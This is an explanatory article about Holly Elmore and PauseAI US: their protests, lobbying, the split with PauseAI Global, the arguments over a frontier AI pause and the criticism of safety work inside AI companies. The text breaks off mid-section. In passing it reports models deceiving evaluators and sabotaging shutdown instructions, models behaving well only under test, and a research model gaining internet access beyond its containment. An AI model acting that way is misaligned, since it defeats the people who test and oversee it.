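# Holly Elmore, PauseAI US and the moral case against building frontier AI

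## Who is Holly Elmore, and what has PauseAI US done?

Holly Elmore is an evolutionary biologist who founded and directs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the training runs meant to surpass them. Elmore argues that nobody knows how to build more powerful systems safely, so governments should stop AI companies from trying until somebody does. She is also known for criticising by name people who work for AI companies despite worrying about AI risk, and some people dislike her for it.

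Elmore came out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early on that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. For years both communities treated the danger mainly as a technical problem they called alignment, which is how to build an AI whose aims do not bring it into conflict with humans. In 2026 the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, asked Elmore how she came to leave those communities. She recalled asking early on why nobody was talking to the public. She was told that the idea sounded too weird and that looking weird would hurt the community.

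In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No major company paused, but the letter popularized the word "pause", and Elmore's next career was campaigning for one.

### From animal welfare to AI

Elmore earned her doctorate at Harvard, where she also organised for EA from 2014 to 2020. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation. She had known the arguments about AI danger for about ten years without working on them.

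The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview from early 2024, gives her fullest early account of the switch. People in AI safety had always told her that public campaigning was hopeless because ordinary people did not grasp the issue and politicians would dismiss you as crazy. After ChatGPT and the pause letter came out, polls showed strong support for regulating AI. Elmore concluded that the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public without sounding extreme, had moved, and that the old reason for staying quiet no longer applied. She expected her colleagues to see the opening too, but few did, and she ended up doing the work herself. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she described her motive more personally, as "my duty to do my part to protect sentient creatures".

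Her colleagues had their own reasons for holding back, and *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, by Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, records one of them at length. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, came to accept that pausing would be better than not pausing. He was much less sure that campaigning for a pause would make the world better, because politics gives so little feedback that he could not tell whether a particular effort helps or harms. Elmore answered that people who hear "Pause AI" take away something simpler than a policy: AI is dangerous, and there is a solution that does not involve building it. Miles did go to her first protest, with a sign that said "Careful Now".

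### A separate organisation on a small budget

Accounts differ on whether PauseAI US began in 2023 or 2024. Elmore was running protests by September 2023, but she was still working on incorporating the group in early 2024. PauseAI says the group registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024.

PauseAI US took its name from a European group. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, beginning with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group grew into an international body, PauseAI Global, which is a Dutch foundation. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates it to 13 February 2024, three weeks after Elmore's registration. National groups in the network typically run their own strategy, and several have their own legal entity. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*,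 an appeal for votes in an online fundraising contest, Elmore described PauseAI US as legally separate from the other PauseAIs. Meindertsma's organisation therefore could not appoint or dismiss her, which came to matter in 2026.

The best view of the group's finances comes from an appeal it posted in November 2024, when it had only enough money to last until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024). It then had three staff: Elmore; Lee Green, its newly hired operations director; and Felix De Simone, an organiser with a background in climate campaigns. Salaries came to $260,000 a year, running costs to about $24,000 and events to $15,000 at most. The group asked for $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025. One supporter gave a bitcoin worth $90,000. Elmore wrote that she had gone without some of her salary and donated a considerable part of the rest to get the organisation through its early stages.

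Tax data are broadly consistent with this. Lucidodata, which compiles nonprofits' tax filings, puts the group's 2024 revenue at $288,000 and its spending at $249,000. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists one grant for that year, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the crowdfunding platform Manifund. Manifund hosted the appeal and took tax-deductible donations for PauseAI US in return for 5% of the group's income. The grant's stated purpose, to fund the group through the second quarter of 2025, matches the appeal's, so the money probably came from donations to the appeal.

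Large funders mostly did not support the group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave it some smaller grants early on but nothing in its main 2024 round. Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, then the biggest EA funder, would not support her "for political reasons". She suspects that money plays a part, because Tallinn has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic and leaves grant decisions to people who, she thinks, favour the industry more than they realise. Another commenter on the appeal disputed the link, saying that Tallinn delegates for mostly unrelated reasons. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence about the 2024 decision itself.

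### The protests

Elmore's first protest took place on 29 September 2023 outside Meta's building in San Francisco, with 25 people by her count. The protesters objected to Meta letting anyone download its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are, in effect, the model. They called this "irreversible proliferation" because a company that later discovers a danger cannot recall the copies. Elmore said there was so much press interest that she could barely handle it. She suspected that many of the journalists already had something to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion to say it. She also found the demand harder to explain than she had expected.

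The second protest took place on 21 October 2023 in a San Francisco park, one of seven around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The protesters wanted the summit to stay focused on safety and not drift into promoting innovation. Their orange shirts got some attention online, but the press took less notice than before. Elmore thought this was because a protest in a California park about a meeting in England needs more explanation than one outside a company's door.

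Partly for that reason she chose OpenAI next. In February 2024, protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters asked the company to pause and to stay out of military work. Elmore had to correct a mistaken description of a protest with the military demand, and a critic took the error as a sign of manipulation. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, she called it an unfortunate mistake that she had tried hard to fix. She was still handling media communications alone, and decided that her first employee would check everything the group sent out.

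The PauseAI network timed two later rounds of protests to international summits. In May 2024, before the Seoul summit, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including the United States. It organised a larger round for the Paris summit in February 2025, with protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joining in. PauseAI US also invited supporters to a protest on 22 November 2024, apparently at Anthropic's office. In June 2025, the network held its biggest protest up to that point outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Because that was a European event, its size is weak evidence of how many people Elmore could mobilise in the United States.

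By 2026 other groups had taken over much of the street protest in the United States. Elmore spoke at a march held by one of them, Stop the AI Race, in March. On 17 September the group rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen, roughly the number Elmore had drawn to Meta three years earlier. A nationwide walkout on 20 October had much broader backing. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race among the partners, but not PauseAI US. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the San Francisco leg, outside OpenAI's headquarters.

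Elmore does not seem to regret the handover. She told Shapira that the early protests, though small, made news because they supplied a "missing mood". A stranger who heard that AI might kill everyone would reasonably wonder why nobody was protesting. Now some people are, and she thinks her group helped start that. The claim is plausible for 2023, when hardly anyone else in America was protesting about the subject. It is much harder to say how much, if at all, her group contributed to the later ones.

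### The rule against breaking the law

PauseAI US protests legally. Elmore rules out violence, and she also rules out disruption, such as blocking an office entrance, which many protest movements consider normal.

Elmore lost some committed activists by enforcing the rule. She removed from PauseAI the people who went on to found StopAI, a group that took direct action against OpenAI. An old list of PauseAI's volunteer teams has Guido Reichstadter, later of StopAI, in charge of "mass mobilization", the job of getting local groups started. StopAI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the outset, according to the LessWrong essay *You can't trust violence*. The two organisations differed over civil disobedience, meaning open and peaceful law-breaking.

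Late in 2025, StopAI said that one of its people had made threats against AI companies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* found that PauseAI had organised a protest with the same person the year before. PauseAI US replied that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". The finding and the reply can both be true, since people who later formed StopAI had been PauseAI volunteers. In April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server.

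Elmore's rule gives her a clear answer to questions about tactics. She can point to people she turned away well before the press began asking, even though doing so hurt the movement somewhat. The rule does not settle the separate dispute over whether harsh language about AI developers can itself do harm.

### From the street to Congress

In the 2024 appeal, PauseAI US described its work as two programmes, protesting and lobbying. A later donation page lists three: media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. It includes protest only as one way of getting into the media.

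De Simone began the lobbying in Washington in August 2024. By November he had spoken with 16 congressional offices from both parties, mostly on committees that deal with technology, and he planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. He reported that many staff had never heard of the idea that people might lose control of an AI system. He presented a pause as "pro-safe innovation", compared it with the rules for aviation and nuclear power, and avoided jargon. He spent much of his time on China. Staff who thought of advanced AI as a weapon would want America to have it first, so he described it as a "doomsday device" that would be just as deadly whoever built it. He also brought material on how governments could check that rivals were keeping to a treaty, such as by tracking chips.

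A potential donor asked what this added, given that the Center for AI Safety and others already had people talking to Congress. Elmore answered with a distinction from the study of social movements between an inside game, which seeks change by working within an institution, and an outside game, which puts pressure on it from outside. She wrote that other groups get their meetings through prestige or money, while PauseAI US would get them through constituents, and that its blunter demand would make the requests of more cautious groups look reasonable. De Simone added that most of the other groups worked on domestic rules, while PauseAI US argued for a treaty.

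Besides the treaty, PauseAI US backs federal and state safeguards, according to a notice recruiting local leaders. In 2024 it campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and held workshops where volunteers emailed and called state legislators. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. PauseAI US then worked with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a ballot measure for 2026 that would have gone further by imposing strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does even if the company was not careless.

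In 2025 PauseAI US turned to fighting federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. In posts that May, PauseAI US (2025) asked followers to contact their senators and mention the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike any provision of a budget bill that has little to do with the budget. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

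PauseAI US relies on local groups to produce such calls. Volunteer leaders spend five to ten hours a week recruiting members, collecting signatures and arranging meetings with their representatives. According to a volunteering advert, *Local Group Leader*, PauseAI US was in 20 American cities; it now claims to have founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. It also runs PauseCon, a training conference that started in Europe. The 2026 event, which one attendee described in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, included lobbying lessons and meetings, as well as a protest.

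Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026 to be closer to this work. She told Shapira that she had expected to spend much of her time protesting directly against the industry, but that the group now concentrates on "quality contacts" between voters and elected officials. She believes 60% to 80% of the public is already on her side, depending on which part of the platform a pollster asks about, and she sees the job as making Congress hear them.

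PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. It credits 500 of the calls with "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". An outsider can confirm that the group urged people to call and that the Senate dropped the 2025 preemption provision, but not that the calls affected the outcome. Spread evenly, 500 calls come to five per senator, and state officials and many other organisations were also fighting the provision. The total is uncertain too, because the group counts calls through an online form that callers have to remember to fill in. The group was raising $10,000 for proper software and had reached $6,375. The form probably misses some calls, as PauseAI US points out, but nobody outside the group has audited the ones it records.

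The group's main claim is even harder to test. PauseAI US has said since 2024 that it can do good without getting a treaty, and that most of its impact will probably come from shifting the Overton window so that moderate measures become easier to pass. Opinion on AI did shift in those years, but ChatGPT, the pause letter and a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all pushed it in the same direction. No one has isolated the contribution of PauseAI US, which has three employees.

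### The break with PauseAI Global

In early September 2026, PauseAI Global told its supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Its stated reason was Elmore's public attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. A volunteer posted the email on LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and a long argument followed. Even some commenters who dislike Elmore's style thought PauseAI Global's reasoning was poor.

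Volunteers were confused, because two organisations with nearly the same name and the same central demand had fallen out. PauseAI US is its own corporation, so the email could not remove Elmore or take the name away from her. Commenters discussed whether one of the groups should rebrand, and one thought PauseAI US might close for lack of funding. Another said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had cut off advocacy groups in general, including PauseAI Global, and guessed that fear of upsetting large funders lay behind the email. A PauseAI volunteer from Britain gave a simpler explanation, which was that people there had hesitated to join because they assumed Elmore spoke for all of PauseAI.

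## What does she mean by a pause, and do the objections defeat it?

In 2023 Elmore defined a pause as "a global, indefinite moratorium on the development of frontier models", to last until developers can safely continue. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in its letter.

PauseAI US still asks for this, and now explains in more detail how to do it. In its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, it calls on governments to regulate the chips that powerful AI needs, to pause training runs above a threshold of computing power, and to cooperate so that no country builds unsafe AI. People could keep using systems below the threshold. The group also now puts a treaty first among its requests. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its volunteers asked Congress for a treaty, above all between the United States and China, that would halt frontier development.

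Elmore argues for a pause on frontier models, which would stop companies from training stronger models now. In a notice recruiting local leaders, however, PauseAI US described the treaty as preventing "smarter-than-human AI" until people know how to make it safe. Read literally, that is a weaker demand, because companies could keep training stronger models until the models came close to human ability.

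The Idealist profile gives no figure for the threshold, but the separate international network does. PauseAI (2024) would forbid training any general-purpose model that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) or is likely to outperform GPT-4, unless its developer could guarantee its safety. On those terms, companies could not train successors to most of today's leading models.

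Elmore has also become stricter about what would end a pause. In 2023 she presented it mainly as time for alignment research, though she allowed that the research might never succeed. In 2026 she told Shapira that no technical solution is enough unless governments control how people use AI, since a system that can do great good can also do great harm. Her definition leaves open who would decide that it is safe to proceed, and on what evidence. PauseAI Global would leave approval of large training runs to an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

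### The argument for stopping now

Elmore's argument begins with the burden of proof. Today a company can generally train a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and she wants the company to show that it is safe before training it. She puts the chance of disaster at 50% to 60%, higher than she used to, but she told Shapira that her case does not depend on disaster being more likely than not.

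Governments already treat medicines this way. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a lighter approach. But an AI company would have difficulty supplying the proof. A drug maker can give its product to a few thousand people and count the harms. Nobody has an equivalent trial for whether an AI system would escape human control, partly because a system might behave well in a test and badly outside it. If regulators demanded near-certainty, the pause could be permanent. Elmore accepts that possibility, but people who think the risk is small have little reason to.

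Some people who favour a pause would save it for the last moment before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. Researchers could then study the models most like the dangerous one. Elmore has three replies:

- Nobody knows where that moment lies.
- If the world did stop there, a single violation could produce superintelligence, so it needs to stop with some room to spare.
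- Winning support for a pause takes an unknown amount of time, so campaigners cannot schedule it to the month.

In a talk on a treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* offers a compromise in which countries sign now but pause only once the risk becomes unacceptable. Critics replied that this means racing to the brink. Much depends on whether tests will give warning, a hope that also underlies Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. A later pause would sacrifice less and protect people about as well if dangerous abilities emerge gradually and testers can see them, but only an early pause helps if those abilities emerge suddenly or models hide them. So far the evidence supports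 both sides a little. Evaluators have caught models deceiving them and sabotaging shutdown instructions, so tests do find some problems, but the same behaviours would make a test unreliable.

The last step is enforcement. Elmore pointed out in 2023 that training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, that Nvidia supplied nearly all of them, and that few companies could afford them. A government that tracks the chips can find the training runs. PauseAI Global's list of enforcement methods includes inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers.

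These chokepoints weaken with time, as Elmore acknowledged. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of any given ability. PauseAI Global expects that someone may eventually be able to train a dangerous system for a few thousand dollars, and suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of algorithms and even improvements to chips. A pause that lasted decades would therefore require much more intrusive control than watching a handful of companies.

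### Precedents from nuclear weapons and biotechnology

PauseAI US points to the Cold War as proof that rivals can restrain themselves, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons. That history shows that enemies can make and check agreements, but the treaties mostly capped arsenals that both sides kept, and they covered missiles that satellites could photograph. The wider effort against proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from building them. If one violation could be fatal, as Elmore fears, an AI treaty would have to work better than that. It would also have to restrict a product that companies sell at a profit to hundreds of millions of people.

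Biotechnology is a closer match in some ways, because scientists stopped before a disaster. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their colleagues largely complied. At the Asilomar conference in 1975 they replaced the halt with safety rules. But the halt was short and covered a narrow class of experiments that scientists had a fair idea how to contain. Most of these scientists worked in universities, with no large industry waiting for the results. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning for much longer, but few people stand to make money from it.

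### What the public wants

In the week after the open letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. A poll that August found 58% support for a six-month pause. Elmore relied on these figures, although the proposal in the news was only for a six-month halt.

Later pollsters asked about conditional pauses, and support held up. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of adults favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed this, and gave them no argument against it.

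That autumn, the Future of Life Institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. But respondents rated each policy separately, and many evidently supported policies that conflict. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and even regulating AI like ordinary software had more support than a pause.

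In AI Policy Institute polling, voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 63% to 17% when the only other choice was no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. In both cases the ban would last until research proved the systems safe, which is close to Elmore's demand, so majority support for her policy depends on whether voters have a middle option.

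Elmore could fairly answer that the middle option was unrealistic, because the institute described standards that would stop AI from evading human control, and she thinks nobody knows how to meet them. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is nearly her position, though people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the question offers no alternative.

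Her claim of 60% to 80% support is therefore accurate for yes-or-no questions about a proposed precaution. PauseAI US overstates the evidence when it refers to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". Most Americans do want AI to slow down. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% think AI is progressing too fast. YouGov (2026) found the same share in July, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in October. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they want to slow development "but not stop it".

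### Compute overhang

Elmore herself said a pause has one major potential harm. If governments limit the computing power companies may use in training, researchers can still find better algorithms. When the limit ends, companies can apply those algorithms to far more computing power all at once, and the next model may be much more capable than anyone expects.

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^26 operations for two years. Suppose also, for illustration, that better algorithms triple the usefulness of each operation every year, and that without a cap the largest run would quadruple in size every year. Multiplying the number of operations by their usefulness gives "effective compute", a rough measure of how much training a model gets.

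| Effective compute of the largest run (start = 1) | No cap | Two-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 12 | 3 |
| After two years, before the cap ends | 144 | 9 |
| First full-size run after the cap ends | 144 | 144 |

The capped world reaches 144 no sooner than the uncapped one, so in this example the pause does not make the danger arrive sooner. The problem is the jump from 9 to 144, a sixteenfold increase with no models in between for researchers to learn from. If companies had trained nothing during the two years, the jump would be from 1 to 144.

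Elmore's remedy in 2023 was what the researcher Jaime Sevilla calls a "moving bright line", a compute limit that rises on a schedule. If governments doubled the limit every six months after the second year, each new generation of models would have about 3.5 times the effective compute of the last, counting better algorithms. Testers would have six months with each generation. She also suggested controlling chip production more tightly, so that fewer unused chips pile up.

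Both measures would help, but a cap that rises over time fits badly with an indefinite pause, because Elmore wants development to resume only when it is safe. Regulators would have to be ready to stop raising the cap whenever tests went badly. To keep capability constant, they would have to lower it, in the example to a ninth of its original level within two years. Overhang is a strong argument against lifting a pause abruptly, but a much weaker one against starting a pause, unless governments are likely to abandon it halfway.

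### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability research at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, thought they might well give up or fail to agree in the first place. In a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she included overhang among several arguments against a pause. She argued that alignment researchers make progress by testing methods on real and increasingly capable models, and that they made little when they had only theory to work with. A pause would take away that feedback. She also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, so development would move to places less concerned about safety.

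A pause would take away less feedback than Belrose's argument suggests. Researchers could still study every existing model below the threshold, and they are far from understanding those. They would lose the chance to discover problems that appear only in stronger models, which matters if stronger models are coming anyway. Elmore also doubts that the present arrangement produces much useful safety work. She told Shapira that the people doing it either work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models, and that the field needs outside regulation before it can function.

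Belrose's point about countries left out is harder for Elmore to answer. A global pause would leave no country out, but a campaign for one might win only a national pause. PauseAI US believes it can do good without a treaty, which is plausible for safety testing or liability law but less plausible for a long American halt that no other country joins.

### The race with China

Opponents who raise that worry most often cite China. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. The volunteers at PauseCon went to Congress with the reply that China does not want to lose control of AI either and has said so publicly. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, told them about a congressional staffer who had asked whether they were the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy had answered that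 a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the United States and China should negotiate as they would have in the Cold War.

PauseAI Global is less consistent. In its proposal, it urges individual countries, particularly the United States, to pause now, but then says nobody can expect countries to give up their competitive advantage for long if others carry on.

The China objection defeats a long unilateral pause but not a treaty, which would bind China as well. Scher adds that racing ahead of China would gain only months for safety work. But a treaty needs a willing China and inspectors whom both governments trust, and neither exists yet. Before talks between the two governments in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw signs of an opening to discuss loss of control over AI but warned that "no one should expect" a treaty from the meeting.

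### The benefits forgone

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, say that delay also harms people. AI already speeds up drug discovery and gives more people access to legal and medical expertise, so during a pause people could die whom a stronger system would have saved. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% of respondents also called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts.

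Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, raised a narrower objection. He thinks building today's models was reckless, but he would hate to go back to the AI of 2022. Since the gamble has paid off so far, he sees no reason to give up the gains. Elmore replied that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. She also questioned whether the gamble had paid off yet, since a model already on sale could still help someone carry out a biological attack. She argued that people learn to turn back by doing it before the danger is imminent. Shapira came to agree with some of this, comparing it to refusing someone another drink even though they might have got home safely.

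His objection counts against withdrawing a model that people already use. It has little force against a halt on training stronger models, because people would keep the benefits of existing ones. The accelerationists' objection does apply to that halt, and its strength depends on how likely disaster is. Someone who accepts Elmore's estimate of 50% to 60% should give up years of medical progress for a good chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk is one in a thousand, the same trade looks doubtful, especially if the pause might fail.

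### Three tests in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Elmore welcomed the withdrawal, though she found the method bizarre. She told Shapira that people who had believed nobody could stop technology now saw that "as soon as the White House wanted to do it, they could".

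The episode shows that a government can quickly take a leading product off the market with powers it already has. But the order covered only Anthropic's released models and did not stop the company from training new ones. Elmore wanted OpenAI's models to get the same treatment. The order also lasted only 19 days, so it is weak evidence of whether a government could withstand commercial pressure for years.

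In September, as Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Some had said similar things before. A March 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such statements make it harder to dismiss a pause as a fringe idea. The speakers give up little by making them, however, because the condition has never been met, and a slowdown while lawmakers write rules is much less than an indefinite moratorium. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something in between. Their planned bill, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September, would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other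 advanced development only until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The halt undercuts any claim that a leading company cannot realistically interrupt its biggest training runs. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it needed no agreement from its competitors. It resumed after cutting off live internet access and tightening its containment. Under Elmore's pause, the company would have had to show that the more capable model it was training would be safe to build.

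## Why does she oppose working with the AI companies?

In 2023 Elmore already had doubts about trying to make AI safer from inside the companies. She wrote that it could confuse the public about the danger, and that the industry might capture people who depended on it for a paycheck. But she still thought inside work and outside pressure could help each other, and she complained that the field applied almost no outside pressure. By 2026 she was telling Shapira that "you don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic". In between, she had watched many former colleagues join Anthropic and the company rewrite the promises that were supposed to make it trustworthy.

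### Negotiators and protesters

Elmore took her model from animal welfare, her old field, where some groups work with companies (the inside game) while others put public pressure on them (the outside game). The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, celebrated when Tyson Foods invested in a company that grows meat from cells, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Activists from Direct Action Everywhere go further, breaking into factory farms at night, carrying animals away and filming what they find. A meat company that fears such publicity has a reason to sign a welfare pledge with a more moderate group.

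AI safety had plenty of people to negotiate with the companies but hardly any to confront them. Several people told Elmore that they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" to win voluntary reforms from companies than hold protests, but she pointed out that the Humane League holds protests too.

The comparison also helps her because animal advocates who negotiate with meat producers rarely take salaries from them, so they can walk away from a bad deal. Many AI safety insiders would have to resign first. But the comparison is weaker on the size of the request. An egg producer can give up cages at a known cost and go on selling eggs, whereas a pause would require an AI company to stop building its next product.

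### Do radicals help moderates?

Elmore also cites older movements. Abolitionists had Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel, Frederick Douglass's speeches and John Brown's armed uprisings. The National Woman's Party pressed President Wilson to support votes for women through lobbying, publicity stunts and civil disobedience. Temperance campaigners won a national ban on alcohol in 1920.

She concedes that causes are hard to prove in such cases. She also chose movements that won, so we can't tell from her list how often protest works. Americans repealed the alcohol ban in 1933, which makes it an awkward precedent for a pause that might have to last much longer than the ban did.

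Researchers have tested the narrower idea that a radical wing helps a movement's moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that moderate civil rights groups received more outside money as Black militancy grew in the 1960s. In 2015 Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns around the world and found that an armed wing gave them no consistent benefit and tended to keep people from joining. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran experiments in which people read about animal rights and climate groups. Readers supported a moderate group more if the same movement also had a group that used radical tactics, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

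That last result is a problem for Elmore, because PauseAI US combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. The group hopes its blunt demand will make cautious groups look reasonable, but this hope has less support than the animal example suggests, since the most radical animal activists break into buildings. However, the experiments measured readers' opinions, and a member of Congress with angry constituents may react differently.

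### How the industry captured its critics

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Elmore's example is a bank inspector who has an office inside the bank and comes to think of the bankers as colleagues. She believes the same thing happened to the AI safety field, even though it never had any power to regulate.

Elmore says the researchers depend on the companies for jobs as well as access, since people who train in technical safety mostly end up in industry, where the good jobs are. Many people on both sides have known each other for years through EA. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Some people in these circles also own shares in the companies and, Elmore suspects, half hope the companies win.

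As a result, she says, warnings don't lead to action. An analyst finds something alarming in a new model, publishes the finding, and happily keeps using the model. She thinks such work can be worse than nothing because it makes people think someone is dealing with the problem. In a June 2026 blog post, Elmore compared the analysts to scouts whose maps are worthless without soldiers to act on them.

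Her main example is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. She says that when she asked when he would write about Anthropic's broken promises, he answered, "When they have a minute to breathe." He did write about them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he asked how far the company had broken its word and listed the commitments it had abandoned, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. So she is wrong that he never criticises Anthropic, but his article does not refute her complaint that criticism changes nobody's behaviour.

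She makes a similar charge against the institutions that fund and advise the field. When she proposed pause advocacy to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, its answers made no sense to her, given that it was willing to look into far stranger causes. She noticed that its technical safety programmes had become a recruiting channel, and concluded that it was helping Anthropic. One employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave more ordinary reasons for caution, saying that calling for a pause might put off the experts whom policymakers trust and that activists sometimes oversimplify. The personal ties give the funder a conflict of interest, but they do not show why it turned her down.

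Elmore also says that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that grew out of EA, recommended OpenAI and Anthropic as the only really good places to work. In 2023 its job board listed posts at both companies under AI safety, including IT support and product work. It also listed government and nonprofit jobs, so "only" is an overstatement.

She advises safety researchers to stay out of frontier companies. She now also doubts most technical safety research, even outside these companies, because she thinks companies are more likely to use the findings to make models more capable.

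### The case for careful insiders

Defenders of safety jobs reply that some of the work requires access to the models. Outsiders cannot easily study how a company trains a system, or test it months before release. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses these jobs, companies will fill them with people who worry less. Insiders can also talk informally with the engineers, keep records of ignored warnings, and go public if a company behaves recklessly.

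Elmore uses the term "Anthropic defense" for the argument that a company had to build AI because otherwise somebody worse would have. She objects that the people making this argument get to invent the alternative they compare themselves with. In 2023 she argued that public pressure would do more than good relations with the companies to get outside evaluators access to their models. With enough pressure, she said, companies might beg evaluators to check their models so that the public and the government would leave them alone.

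A law requiring AI companies to give outside researchers access would serve those researchers better than friendly relations with the companies do. Until one exists, a researcher who leaves loses the chance to study unreleased models, and Elmore gives that loss little weight. The hiring argument is harder to judge because its strength depends on who is hired. It is persuasive for a security engineer whom the company would replace within a month, but much less so for a respected critic whose arrival reassures other staff.

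Insiders also need some freedom to speak. Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic makes people sign the same kinds of non-disparagement agreements that caused outrage at OpenAI. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) not to impose such terms in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Her claim conflicts with that policy, although the policy does not show what every earlier contract contained.

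Even an insider who can speak needs some way to make the company stop, and responsible scaling policies were supposed to provide one.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

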